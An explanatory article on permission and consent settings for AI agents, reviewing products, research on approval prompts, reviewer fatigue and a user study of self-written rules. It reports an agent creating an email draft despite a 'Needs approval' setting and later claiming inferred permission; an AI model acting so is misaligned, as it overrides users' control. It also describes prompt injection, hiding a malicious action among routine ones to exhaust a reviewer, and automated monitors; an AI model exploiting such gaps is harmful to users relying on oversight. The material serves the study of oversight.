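# How users set permissions and consent defaults for software agents

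## What it means to give a software agent permission

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to take actions for a user. It may send mail, buy things, delete files or run commands on a computer. A user can ignore bad advice from a chatbot, but an agent may act on a bad decision, such as spending money, before the user can stop it. Users therefore have to decide what an agent may do by itself, what it must ask about first and what it may never do, either by choosing the settings or by leaving the defaults in place.

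Users can control a software agent's actions through case-by-case confirmation or standing rules. With case-by-case confirmation, the agent stops before each action and sends a permission request, a message that asks the user to allow or refuse that action. With a standing rule, the user decides in advance for a whole class of actions. The rule takes one of three values: *allow* lets the actions run without a question, *never* blocks them, and *ask* sends each one back to the user. A standing rule takes thought once instead of a little attention for every action, but it also covers situations the user didn't foresee. How people weigh this tradeoff, and whether the settings they say they want match the ones they choose, are questions for behavioural economics and for usable security, the study of how people work with security controls in practice.

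### One trip, step by step

A user might ask an agent to arrange three days in Lisbon in May and a car to the airport. Such a job can involve browsing the web for recommendations, searching for flights through programming interfaces, or messaging an airline agent in ordinary language to arrange the booking, according to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) breaks a flight booking into steps. The agent works out that it needs a travel reservation tool and some facts about the user, such as a name and date of birth. It drafts a plan to search, supply payment details and book. It takes some of the facts from the request and some from its stored memory, and may ask the user only for the card number.

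The language model proposes an action, such as calling the booking tool with a particular flight, passenger and card, and other software executes it. A permission layer between the two compares the proposal with the rules in force, then lets the action run, blocks it, or holds it and sends the user a permission request. The result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. When an action is blocked in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work on files and connected services, the model may look for a safer way to finish the task or pause and ask, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*.

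Some products combine approval rules with technical limits on what the agent can do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask, from the sandbox, which limits what a command can access or change. By default, commands run on the user's own machine can write only in the current workspace and cannot access the network. When the agent asks for approval, it is often asking to exceed the sandbox's limits.

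### The parts of a grant

A usable permission specifies the class of action, the data involved or the party who receives it, the amount, how long the permission lasts, and who can revoke it. "You may book things for me" leaves most of this out. Users soon find that they need these details. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, someone who maintained a work backlog in the note-taking service Notion complained of having to approve the same low-risk update repeatedly. The writer proposed several limited permissions: one specific action, updates to selected databases, or bulk updates for the next 30 minutes. Destructive actions would still need confirmation, and the user could view and revoke the permissions in the settings.

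The class of action a permission covers is hard to define because products tend to attach rules to tools, while users care about results. A user can set one of Claude's connected tools to "Always ask", but Anthropic warns that Claude may be able to get the same information through a different tool without asking. Acceptable recipients also differ between users. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) imagine a product-wide rule that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines. The rule would block a user who wants to book through a specialist travel service, yet still allow sharing for a user who never wants the details sent. They therefore argue for permissions that each user can set.

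Users have less control over how much an agent can spend. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels for connected apps: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. None sets a price limit, so a user cannot use them to allow a $35 ride but not a $900 flight. Permissions usually last for either one action or indefinitely. In Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, users can allow a single action or all future actions on a site. Even with the broader permission, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the agent still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation.

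Someone other than the user who gave a permission may be able to limit or revoke it. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, an organisation's owners can restrict a connected service, for example to reading mail but not sending it, and members cannot override the restriction. Owners also control whether members may give lasting approval to tools that write data. This setting is off by default, and while it is off Cowork ignores any such approvals that members saved earlier, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Revoking a permission can also do less than a user expects. Tightening an app's permission in ChatGPT changes when the agent asks for approval but leaves the app connected. OpenAI directs users to disconnect the account to end access.

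When the user makes no choice, a default chosen by someone else applies. Anthropic sets every tool from a custom connector (a link to an outside service that the user adds by hand) to "Ask each time" by default. Providers also fix some settings so that users cannot change them. In the Lisbon booking, what happens at the payment page would depend on the product. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the browser will ask the user before it confirms a booking or makes a payment, even on a site the user has already allowed. Anthropic does not allow Claude in Chrome to make purchases, whatever the user has permitted.

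### Task, preference and harm

Suppose a user asks an agent for a car to the airport, and the agent finds one for $35. The task calls for booking it, and the booking does no harm because the price is ordinary and the firm is genuine. The user may still want to see the pick-up time before the agent commits. Whether the task calls for an action, whether the user wants the agent to take that kind of action without asking first, and whether the action is harmful are three separate questions, and their answers can differ in several ways.

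| Action during the trip | Did the task call for it? | Does this user want it done unasked? | Is it harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the $35 airport ride | Yes | No | No |
| Add the flight times to the user's calendar | No | Yes | No |
| Pay a small deposit to a fraudulent hotel site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give the passport number to a tool that has no need of it | No | No | Yes |

The calendar entry is overreach, an action beyond what the task called for, even though this user would be glad of it. Standing rules handle the deposit badly. The user asked for a hotel and is happy for small deposits to go through, but the rule that allows them also allows the fraudulent one. Wu and colleagues give a version of the passport case in which a malicious, compromised or buggy reservation tool directs the agent to include passport numbers for domestic flights.

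A check designed to answer one of these questions can easily fail to answer another. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model decides in place of the user whether an action runs. Anthropic says this model blocks actions that escalate beyond the request, target unrecognised infrastructure, or appear to follow from hostile content the agent has read. These tests cover task and harm, and an action like the $35 ride would rightly pass them all. Only an ask rule would catch it, and explicit ask rules still force a prompt in auto mode.

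### Why phone permissions fit agents badly

Most people know software permissions from their phones, and agent makers have borrowed from that model. Phones have used both install-time permissions, where the user approves a list of resources when installing an app, and runtime permissions, where the user decides when the app first tries to use a resource such as the camera or location. Smartphone platforms have largely converged on runtime permissions.

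Wu and colleagues argue that agents break the assumptions behind both install-time permission lists and runtime prompts. An install-time list works only if the developer knows what the app will need. An agent's actions depend on the request and on what its tools return as it works, so nobody can write the list beforehand. A person who installed an agent in January to tidy a mailbox may ask it in April to book a trip to Lisbon. Runtime prompts avoid that problem, but they suit programs that need only a few resources and ask for them while the user is already tapping through screens. Booking one trip may require a name, a date of birth, travel dates, a home city, a calendar, a card and perhaps a passport number, and each may go to several companies. Prompting the user every time would undo the automation they wanted.

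Wu and colleagues think an older model, install-time permission, could still suit the step where a user first connects an outside account to an agent. But connecting a mailbox settles only that the agent can reach it, not which messages the agent may read for a given task or whether it may send one.

Data requests written in natural language can also be ambiguous. Wu and colleagues point out that a tool may request "relevant" user data and the model may interpret the word more broadly than the tool's developer intended. A phone's location permission has its own ambiguities, but the phone can recognize an app's request for location without interpreting a sentence.

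### What researchers propose and what companies sell

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems from 2024 to 2026 that let users influence an agent's permissions. They sorted the systems by how the user states a policy, how the system turns it into an internal rule, and how it enforces the rule.

For the first step, six systems accept plain language, five offer a fixed menu such as "always, once, never", three use security labels that mark data as public or private, two use structured rules, and one lets users write code. (One system is counted in two of these groups.) The remaining five give users no way to state a policy and instead predict one from the request or its context. In the second step, nine systems can apply the user's rule exactly as given, while others use a model to translate or guess it. Systems that guess more give the user less work but make it harder to know which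 rule is in force.

For the third step, twelve systems can check actions with ordinary code, which always gives the same answer for the same action and rule. Most of the rest rely on a model, either to judge the action or to write the code that checks it. Michael and Roesner consider both methods weaker because models vary in their answers and remain open to prompt injection, in which a model treats text planted in a web page or email as an instruction. Only three systems ask the user during the task.

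Twelve of the 21 systems require little effort from the user and eleven state rules in a formally precise way, but none combines both qualities with predictable enforcement. Only six clearly let users edit or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow this only between sessions. Another two learn from what the user allows or denies, but offer no way to prevent or undo this learning.

Michael and Roesner then tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026, granting permissions, running tasks under each setting and trying to revoke the permissions. These products were better at letting users edit permissions, but they tended to offer only a choice between frequent prompts and a reviewing model that users could barely see or steer. The companies' documentation shows that several details have changed since.

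ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode then required approval for every action a permission covered, and the two researchers found no way to grant it in advance. The four levels now available include advance approval. ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* states that the mode is no longer available and refers users to a cloud browser, where the agent asks by default before it visits a new website. Users can allow or block individual sites and clear saved sign-ins.

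By default, Codex sent its requests to the user. It also had a visible switch for automated review, but the switch applied to every tool in the session at once. Since version 2.1.283, Anthropic's Claude Code has instead used auto mode as the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

With email drafts set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created one without asking, and the browser log marked the action as requiring no approval. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, but the reply conflates two of the questions above. The task called for a draft, but the setting recorded that the user still wanted to be asked. Michael and Roesner reproduced the result at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic.

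Anthropic now documents this kind of review. In Manual mode, a tool labeled "Needs approval" triggers a request for the user's approval. In Auto mode, the same tool runs without a request unless an automated check flags the action. Auto mode is becoming the default on most paid plans, though not on Enterprise. Anthropic is also gradually introducing a separate "Always ask" setting, which is meant to require approval in every mode. Clicking "Always allow" later, even in a chat on a phone, overrides that setting.

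In Cowork, the fifth agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to revoke a session's access once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder. A new session started without that access, but the old one stayed in the history and regained it when reopened, despite an on-screen warning that suggested otherwise. Users could remove the access only by uninstalling the app or using the operating system's controls, where those existed. Anthropic's current guide explains how to delete a whole task but not how to revoke access to a folder.

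## When asking each time is worth its cost

A permission request takes a little of the user's attention and may prevent a harmful action. Whether it is worth sending depends on how often that kind of action goes wrong, how much harm a bad one does, and how reliably the user spots it.

Let *h* be the share of harmful actions in the class, *L* the loss if a harmful one runs, and *B* the benefit if a harmless one runs. Answering a request costs the user *c* in time and interruption. The user refuses a harmful action with probability *d*, the detection rate, and mistakenly refuses a harmless one with probability *f*. "Harmful" covers anything the user would have wanted stopped, so a ride booked for the wrong hour counts, with a small *L*. The average action is then worth:

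| Setting | Value per action |
|---|---|
| Allow | (1−h)·B − h·L |
| Ask | (1−h)(1−f)·B − h(1−d)·L − c |
| Never | 0 |

Subtracting the first row from the second shows that asking beats an allow rule when

h·d·L > c + (1−h)·f·B

The left side is the loss that the user's refusals prevent. The right side is the cost of answering plus the value of good actions refused by mistake. Asking beats a never rule when the second row is above zero:

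(1−h)(1−f)·B > c + h(1−d)·L

Here the good actions that get through have to outweigh the cost of answering and the harm that the user misses.

### An illustrative example

Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful (h = 0.001), a harmful action costs $2,000, answering a prompt costs 10 cents, and the user never refuses a harmless action (f = 0). These figures are invented. Under an allow rule, the expected loss per action is $2.00. If the agent asks each time, a user who catches 90% of harmful actions saves $1.80 of that, before the cost of answering. A user who catches 13.6% saves $0.27. At 5%, the saving equals the 10-cent cost of answering, so asking breaks even.

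Reviewers had detection rates of 13.6% and about 5% in some experiments, but some reviewers do much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who confirmed every action refused about 60% of the overreach they saw.

Mistaken refusals raise the detection rate at which asking breaks even. If a harmless action is worth $5 and the user refuses 2% of such actions, asking costs another 10 cents per action, and the break-even rate doubles from 5% to 10%.

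Poor detection also strengthens the case for a never rule. With the same $5 benefit and no mistaken refusals, asking is the best of the three settings only while the share of harmful actions lies between two limits:

| Detection rate | Asking beats *allow* if harm is more common than | Asking beats *never* if harm is rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 42 |
| 13.6% | 1 in 2,720 | 1 in 354 |
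| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 389 |

An agent should ask an attentive user about a wide range of actions, but for an inattentive user it should rely mostly on standing rules that block the more dangerous classes of action and allow the safer ones. This is hard to apply because hardly anyone knows *h*, and a prompt injection can raise it without warning.

### What happens when attention runs out

The calculation so far treats each request as independent of the others. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption and lets the detection rate fall as requests pile up. If the reviewer has handled ℓ requests and can handle *C* before tiring, the detection rate is

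r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every harmful action up to the 25th request, half at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

This changes the decision because a request that looks worthwhile by itself can make the reviewer more likely to miss a problem in a more important one. In a hypothetical day of 100 actions, each would cost $2,000 if harmful. Ten are risky, with a 1% chance of harm, and ninety are routine, with a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the agent asks only about the ten risky actions, the reviewer stays alert and the requests save $199 after the cost of answering. If it asks about all 100 in random order, Turan's formula gives an average detection rate of 55.6%. Each routine request still saves slightly more than the 10 cents it costs to answer, so it passes the break-even test, but the total saving falls to about $111 because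 the reviewer misses many of the risky actions.

Turan's own simulation used 125 coding-agent actions, each labelled by hand as safe, needing approval or to be blocked. Fixed rules and a language model scored each action's risk, and actions at or above a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer. When the reviewer was perfect and missed dangers carried a heavy penalty, the best policy was to refer almost everything, but when the reviewer tired, referring fewer actions was safer. At a capacity of 25, the best policy referred 64% of actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when every action was referred. At a capacity of 50, it referred 72% and let through 22%, compared with 39% when every action was referred.

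An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system referred 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it referred 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

The shape of these results follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. Their levels mean little for everyday use because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous. Turan borrowed the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), where simulated performance peaks before it declines. There is some sign of this decline in real work. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), among reviewers of agent-written code whose approval rates changed noticeably, 65% came to approve more.

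The cost of answering also varies from one request to the next. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) separate the costs of notifying a person, getting an answer, and delaying the task. When several agents share one person, each question also holds up the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately can always put the right question first. Their alternative estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other. In simulations, it cut total costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

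Limiting how many questions an agent can ask may reduce its performance only slightly. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) limited agents to between one and three questions per customer-service task. The limits cut a measure of the user's effort by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of the score they earned with unlimited questions. But the users were simulated, the questions were mostly about missing details, and mandatory confirmations did not count towards the limit. A limit on permission requests would also need a rule for what the agent does with an unapproved payment once it reaches the limit, because it can't settle that with a reasonable guess, as it could a shirt size.

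### Deciding before or after the facts are known

Lawmakers face a similar choice. They can write a rule, such as a speed limit, which fixes in advance what counts as driving too fast, or a standard, such as a ban on "unreasonable speed", which leaves a court to decide afterwards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that a rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time someone has to interpret or apply it. Rules are therefore better for situations that come up often, and standards for rare and varied ones.

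If a user spends $5 worth of effort on a good standing rule for an agent, and the rule saves 10 cents' worth of effort on each request, the user breaks even after 50 requests, provided the results are as good as if the user had decided each time. A standing rule makes sense for a daily update to a work backlog, but probably not for a flight booked once a year.

Kaplow separates when to decide from how detailed the law should be. A standing rule can be detailed, such as "allow rides to the airport under $50 on days when I have a flight", though it takes more work to write in advance. When people object that standing rules are crude, they often have in mind rules like "allow rides", which covers the $900 trip as well as the $35 one. Some products, such as ChatGPT with its four permission levels, offer only crude rules.

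A permission request reaches the user before the agent acts, while a court usually applies a legal standard after the driver has sped. Asking can therefore prevent harm as well as assign blame for it, an advantage that Kaplow's standards mostly lack.

That advantage comes from information. A rule written in January has to rest on what rides are usually like. A request in May can show the price, the firm and the pick-up time. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until such facts arrive its option value. The formulas above put a ceiling on it. Even a user who never makes a mistake gains, compared with the better of the two fixed rules, only

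min(h·L, (1−h)·B) − c

In the first example, with a $5 benefit, this comes to $1.90 per action. If nearly all actions in a class are safe, or nearly all are harmful, the user learns almost nothing from being asked. The gain also disappears if the request leaves out the fact that matters, such as the pick-up time.

Asking before acting is worth less if the user can undo the action later. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), if the user can correct a mistake, the agent adds the expected gain from a second attempt, minus the burden of the correction, to the value of acting at once. This term is zero if the interaction ends when the agent acts. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) likewise treats reversible and irreversible actions as separate options and penalises irreversible ones that lack the required authorisation. A user can delete a wrong calendar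 entry in a few seconds but can't recover the price of a wrong non-refundable ticket.

### Horvitz's thresholds

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out when software should act for a user, ask first, or do nothing. His test case was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

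Horvitz assigns a utility, *u*, to each combination of what the software does and what the user wants. Write *A* for acting, *G* for the case where the user has the goal in question, and ¬ for "not". If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utility of acting is p·u(A,G) + (1−p)·u(A,¬G), and that of doing nothing is p·u(¬A,G) + (1−p)·u(¬A,¬G). Setting them equal gives the threshold above which the software should act:

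p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]}

The software should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above a threshold. That threshold is the loss from an unwanted action divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from failing to take a wanted one. If an unwanted appointment loses 9 points and a missed one loses 6, the threshold is 9/15, or 60%.

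If the software can also ask the user, it needs two thresholds, one for asking and a higher one for acting. Suppose a question carries a penalty of 1 point if the user wanted the appointment and 2 points if not. LookOut should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants the appointment is below about 29%, ask when it is between 29% and 87.5%, and act when it is higher. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an interruption is more disruptive, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because inaction does more harm.

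LookOut's users could change the utilities or set the two thresholds directly. That amounts to a standing rule based on the software's confidence, whereas most of the agent settings described earlier depend on the type of action.

Horvitz's scheme needs some changes before it fits a modern agent. LookOut's worst mistake was an unwanted calendar window, and *p* measured whether the user wanted help, not whether the help was safe. An agent can be 99% sure that a user wants a hotel and still pay a fraudulent one. Horvitz also gives a question a fixed value for each thing the user might want, so the scheme doesn't separately account for a user who clicks "yes" without reading. The detection rate in the break-even conditions does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends the comparison to language-model agents and adds separate penalties for interruptions, questions, reversing mistakes and loss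 of privacy.

### When to check a task with many steps

LookOut made one decision at a time, but an agent may take 16 steps to edit an image, and a mistake in the third step can ruin the later ones. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) ask how often the user should check the agent's work during such a task.

In an initial study, eight people used three existing agents on five tasks, including hotel booking and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants mostly followed the same cycle. They *confirmed* the result by comparing the final screen with their request. If it looked wrong, they *diagnosed* the problem by checking the steps from the beginning until they found the first error. They then *corrected* the agent by explaining the mistake, and the agent *redid* the work from that point. All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached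 correction. Seven participants disliked checking only at the end, but one said that if every step needed checking, it would be easier to do the job alone.

Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a formula for the user's expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. If confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing take the same time at every step, the expected time to finish is

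T[i,j] = t_confirm + P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) · V(j) + Σ P(first error is at step m) · [(m−i)·t_diagnose + t_correct + (j−m+1)·t_redo + V(m−1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i*+1 to *j*. *V*(*j*) is the expected time remaining from step *j* under the best schedule, and it is zero after the final check. If the user finds an error at step *m*, they have inspected every step since the last check, and the agent must repeat every step from *m* to *j*. The calculation then resumes from step *m*−1, the last step known to be right, because the corrected step could fail again. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and, for each starting point, picks the next check that minimises the expected time remaining.

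The paper's example has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The best schedule checks after step 2 and again after step 5. If the first check shows that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, the next check moves to step 3, since the agent still has to get the unreliable second step right. The formula gives an expected time of 7.5 units for this schedule, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. These totals leave out the agent's first run and the time spent explaining corrections. Zhou and colleagues drop the correction time from the algorithm because the user has to correct every error no matter when the checks happen.

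They then tested the method on 48 people with a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. Scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference.

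With scheduled checks, people spent more time confirming but less time diagnosing errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work. Each confirmation was 38% shorter because people had fewer steps to think about. Most of the time saved came when errors occurred near the start of the task, where the checks cut the time by about 29%. The checks saved about 2% when errors occurred in the middle, and made the task 4.5% slower when errors occurred late.

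The experiment compared the schedule only with a single final check, so the 81% figure doesn't show that people prefer the schedule to approving every step. In a separate simulation with 5,000 runs per schedule, both very frequent and very rare checks took longer than the schedule the algorithm chose. Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered easy, such as filling a shopping cart, even though agents often failed at them.

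The study's error rates are out of date, because Zhou and colleagues based them on agents that completed only about 30% of multi-step benchmark tasks. Their method still works for better agents, but the best schedule then has far fewer checks. In the five-step example, if every step succeeds 95% of the time, the best schedule is one check at the end, which takes 2.8 units, compared with 5.8 for checking every step. For a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues found that the user should check almost every step when each step succeeds 70% of the time or less. The number of checks drops quickly once the rate passes 80%, and at 99% only the final check remains. About 15% of runs would still contain an error at that point, but finding and fixing those errors afterwards would be quicker than interrupting the other 85% of runs.

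An agent that is accurate on average can still be unreliable at certain steps. When Zhou and colleagues set the success rate of four steps in the middle of the task to 75% and made the others more reliable, the algorithm placed more checks around those four. A user might therefore want to check even a generally dependable agent when it reaches an unfamiliar website.

The schedule also assumes that the user notices every error at a check, but even the eight people in the first study failed to identify an existing error in five of their 40 trials. And the schedule accounts only for time. A final check is an efficient way to catch a badly cropped image, but in the Lisbon booking it would come after the agent had paid for the flights. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

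## What people choose when they can set rules in advance

A standing rule can stop a payment when nobody is watching, unlike a scheduled check, which requires the user to come back and look. But the user must be willing to decide in advance what the agent may do. In August 2026, Ting Yan tested whether people outside the software industry would do this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared people who wrote their own rules with people who confirmed every action and people who had automated review.

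### The experiment

Yan recruited US adults through UserTesting, an online research panel, and paid each $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. After Yan applied exclusion criteria set in advance, 113 people remained. They supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, with the inbox and calendar in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and the remaining travel plans in the evening. The assistant had no access to real accounts.

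The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the day's stated goals, such as adding the trip to the calendar, booking a $35 airport ride, messaging a roommate and deleting a duplicate itinerary. The other seven were overreach, either taking steps the task didn't need, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, or reading data it didn't need, such as recent bank transactions. Every participant saw the same plain description of each action, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

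One group of 34 people allowed or refused each of the 18 actions themselves. A second group of 44 had automated review. Before the study, a Claude model had judged each action against the task and either allowed it or referred it to the user. It allowed eight and referred ten, including all seven overreach actions, so in both groups an overreach action could run only if the participant approved it.

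The remaining 35 people set one rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They could choose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". No option was preselected, so a default cannot explain their choices. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the four categories and ran automatically.

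Before the simulated day, everyone also answered eight questions, two for each category, with the same three choices. One question was whether the assistant should pay a necessary fee of under $40 to finish a job the user had given it. Another was whether it should buy an optional extra the user hadn't requested. Yan used the answers only to compare them with later decisions, not to set anyone's rules.

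Yan measured the share of overreach that each arrangement blocked, the share of required actions that went through, the number of permission requests, and the total time people spent on permissions, including writing rules.

### What happened

| | Confirm everything | Automated review | Self-set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
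| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who confirmed everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Each person who set rules let through about 1.4 more overreach actions over the day, on average, than people who confirmed everything. Most required actions went through in all three groups.

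Few of the rules settled in advance what the agent could do. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories, and another 15 chose it for three.

Each of the 35 participants faced seven overreach actions, 245 in all. Ask rules sent 199 of these to the participants, who approved 133 and refused 66. Allow rules let 15 run without asking, and never rules blocked 31. So 148 overreach actions ran, 133 of them with a participant's explicit approval. Only two participants approved none.

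Setting rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. Five of the roughly seven requests eliminated were for the five actions outside the categories, so they did not depend on the rules people wrote. Participants' own "allow" and "never" rules eliminated only about two requests per person.

Setting rules did not reliably reduce total time. The adjusted saving was 12.9 seconds, with a confidence interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. People with rules spent about 98 seconds answering requests, which leaves about 31 seconds for writing the four rules. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use because users write the rules only once. That is plausible, but with rules like these, most of the savings would come from actions the designer had left out of the categories.

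The findings did not support Yan's prediction that rules would save time, or the prediction that their results would match people's earlier answers better than automated review did. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, and their ratings of effort, uncertainty and willingness to use such a system did not differ reliably between groups.

### Did writing rules make people more permissive?

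When a request reached them, people who had written rules approved 66.8% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% among people who confirmed everything. The difference runs through all seven actions:

| Overreach action | Confirm everything | Automated review | Self-set rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
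| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

These approval rates cover different sets of cases. Someone who had written "never" for private information saw no request about bank transactions, so the last column leaves out some of the people most likely to refuse, as well as people who had written "allow". The share of all overreaching actions that ran avoids this problem because it also counts actions decided by a rule. It was 60.4% (148 of 245) for people with rules and 40.3% (96 of 238) for people who confirmed everything.

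The same counts show that the missing cases cannot account for the whole gap. If the 35 people had received a request for every overreach action, refused all 46 that their rules decided (including the 15 they had chosen to allow), and kept their other answers the same, they would still have approved 133 of 245 requests, or 54%.

The gap is slightly wider if the airport call is excluded, with approval rates of 32% for people who confirmed everything and 61% for people with rules. The call counts as overreach because the task didn't request it, but almost everyone was happy for the assistant to make it. The study measured departures from the task, not damage, and some participants may simply have liked the idea of a lounge pass.

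Recruitment is a more serious worry. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. The random phase produced 94 usable participants, but only 16 were in the rules group, about half of an even share. If having to write rules made people more likely to give up, those who finished may have differed from the other groups from the start. Excluding the later recruits doesn't rule this out, but it does show that they didn't create the result. Among the original 94, people with rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than people who confirmed everything and 19.0 points less than people with automated review.

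When Yan applied a stricter correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from confirming everything remained statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the difference from automated review did not (p = 0.068).

It is unclear why writing rules would make people more permissive. Fatigue is an unlikely reason, since people with rules answered fewer requests and spent slightly longer on each one (about 9 seconds, compared with 8 for people who confirmed everything). Perhaps people who have just written rules feel they have already dealt with the dangerous cases and treat later requests as a formality. The experiment can't test this, because the groups differed in their instructions, the timing of their decisions and the mix of requests they saw.

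The participants also had nothing at stake. A careless click didn't cost them $25 or expose their messages, and people may be less careful with a fictional bank account than with their own. This probably raised approvals in every group, so the percentages are more doubtful than the ranking of the three arrangements.

### Why so many people chose "ask"

The answers people gave before the simulated day offer some clues. Each participant had answered two questions for each category, which gives 140 pairs of answers to compare with the 140 rules:

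| The two earlier answers | Pairs | Followed by an ask rule |
|---|---|---|
| Different from each other | 66 | 53 |
| Both "ask" | 52 | 51 |
| Both "allow" or both "never" | 22 | 10 |

The 53 ask rules in the first row fit the idea that the categories were too broad. A person might be happy for the assistant to pay a small fee that a job requires but not want it to buy extras. A single rule for spending money can't allow one and forbid the other, so "ask" is the sensible choice. The 51 ask rules in the second row look more like a wish to be consulted, since these people had wanted to decide for themselves in both specific cases. The people in the last row had given the same firm answer twice, but they chose the matching rule in only 11 of 22 cases.

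Firm rules turned out to be blunt. Outside the private-information category, participants wrote only six never rules, which together blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 actions that the task needed. For example, a user who forbids all spending to avoid the lounge pass also stops the agent from paying for the ride to the airport.

The breadth of the categories can't be the whole explanation, because "ask" was also the most common choice for private information, where both actions, reading bank transactions and reading private messages, were overreach. A "never" rule would have stopped them without hindering the task. Ten people chose "never" and two chose "allow", but 23 chose "ask". Those 23 received 46 requests and approved 32 of them. If all 23 had chosen "never" and nothing else had changed, the share of overreaching actions that ran would have fallen from 60% to 47%, which is still higher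 than the 40% among people who were asked to confirm every action.

The participants couldn't know that "never" would not interfere with the task. They wrote the rule before they saw the day's actions, and an assistant might plausibly need private information to arrange a trip. One required action was to search the user's inbox for trip confirmations. Yan placed that search outside the four categories, but a participant could reasonably have expected a ban on private information to block it.

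Choosing "ask" lets people who are unsure postpone the decision until they have more information, but this helps only if they then use that information. A request to read bank transactions "to help with budgeting" gave users most of what they needed to see that the trip didn't require this access, but 15 of the 23 people who received the request still approved it.

People may also have chosen "ask" because it sat between two more extreme options. In experiments on consumer choice, reported in *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) found that products become more popular when they are the middle option, a pattern called the compromise effect. Simonson's explanation is that people who are unsure what they want look for the choice that is easiest to justify. Someone who can't decide whether price or quality matters more can defend the middle option as a bit of both.

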